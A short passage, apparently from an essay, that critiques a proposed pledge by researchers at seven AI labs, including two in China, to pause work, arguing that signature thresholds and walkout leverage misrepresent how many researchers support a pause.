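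The requirement to reach *N* at every lab creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. The proposal lists seven labs, including two in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of getting enough signatures, all seven would succeed only 21% of the time. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny, and foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas along with their jobs. A low number of pledges would therefore not show that few researchers want a pause.

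A successful pledge wouldn't show that most researchers support it. If 70 essential people walked out of a lab with 1,000 researchers, they could slow its work even if the other 930 disagreed. Their leverage may not last, since labs will need them less as AI takes over more of the research.
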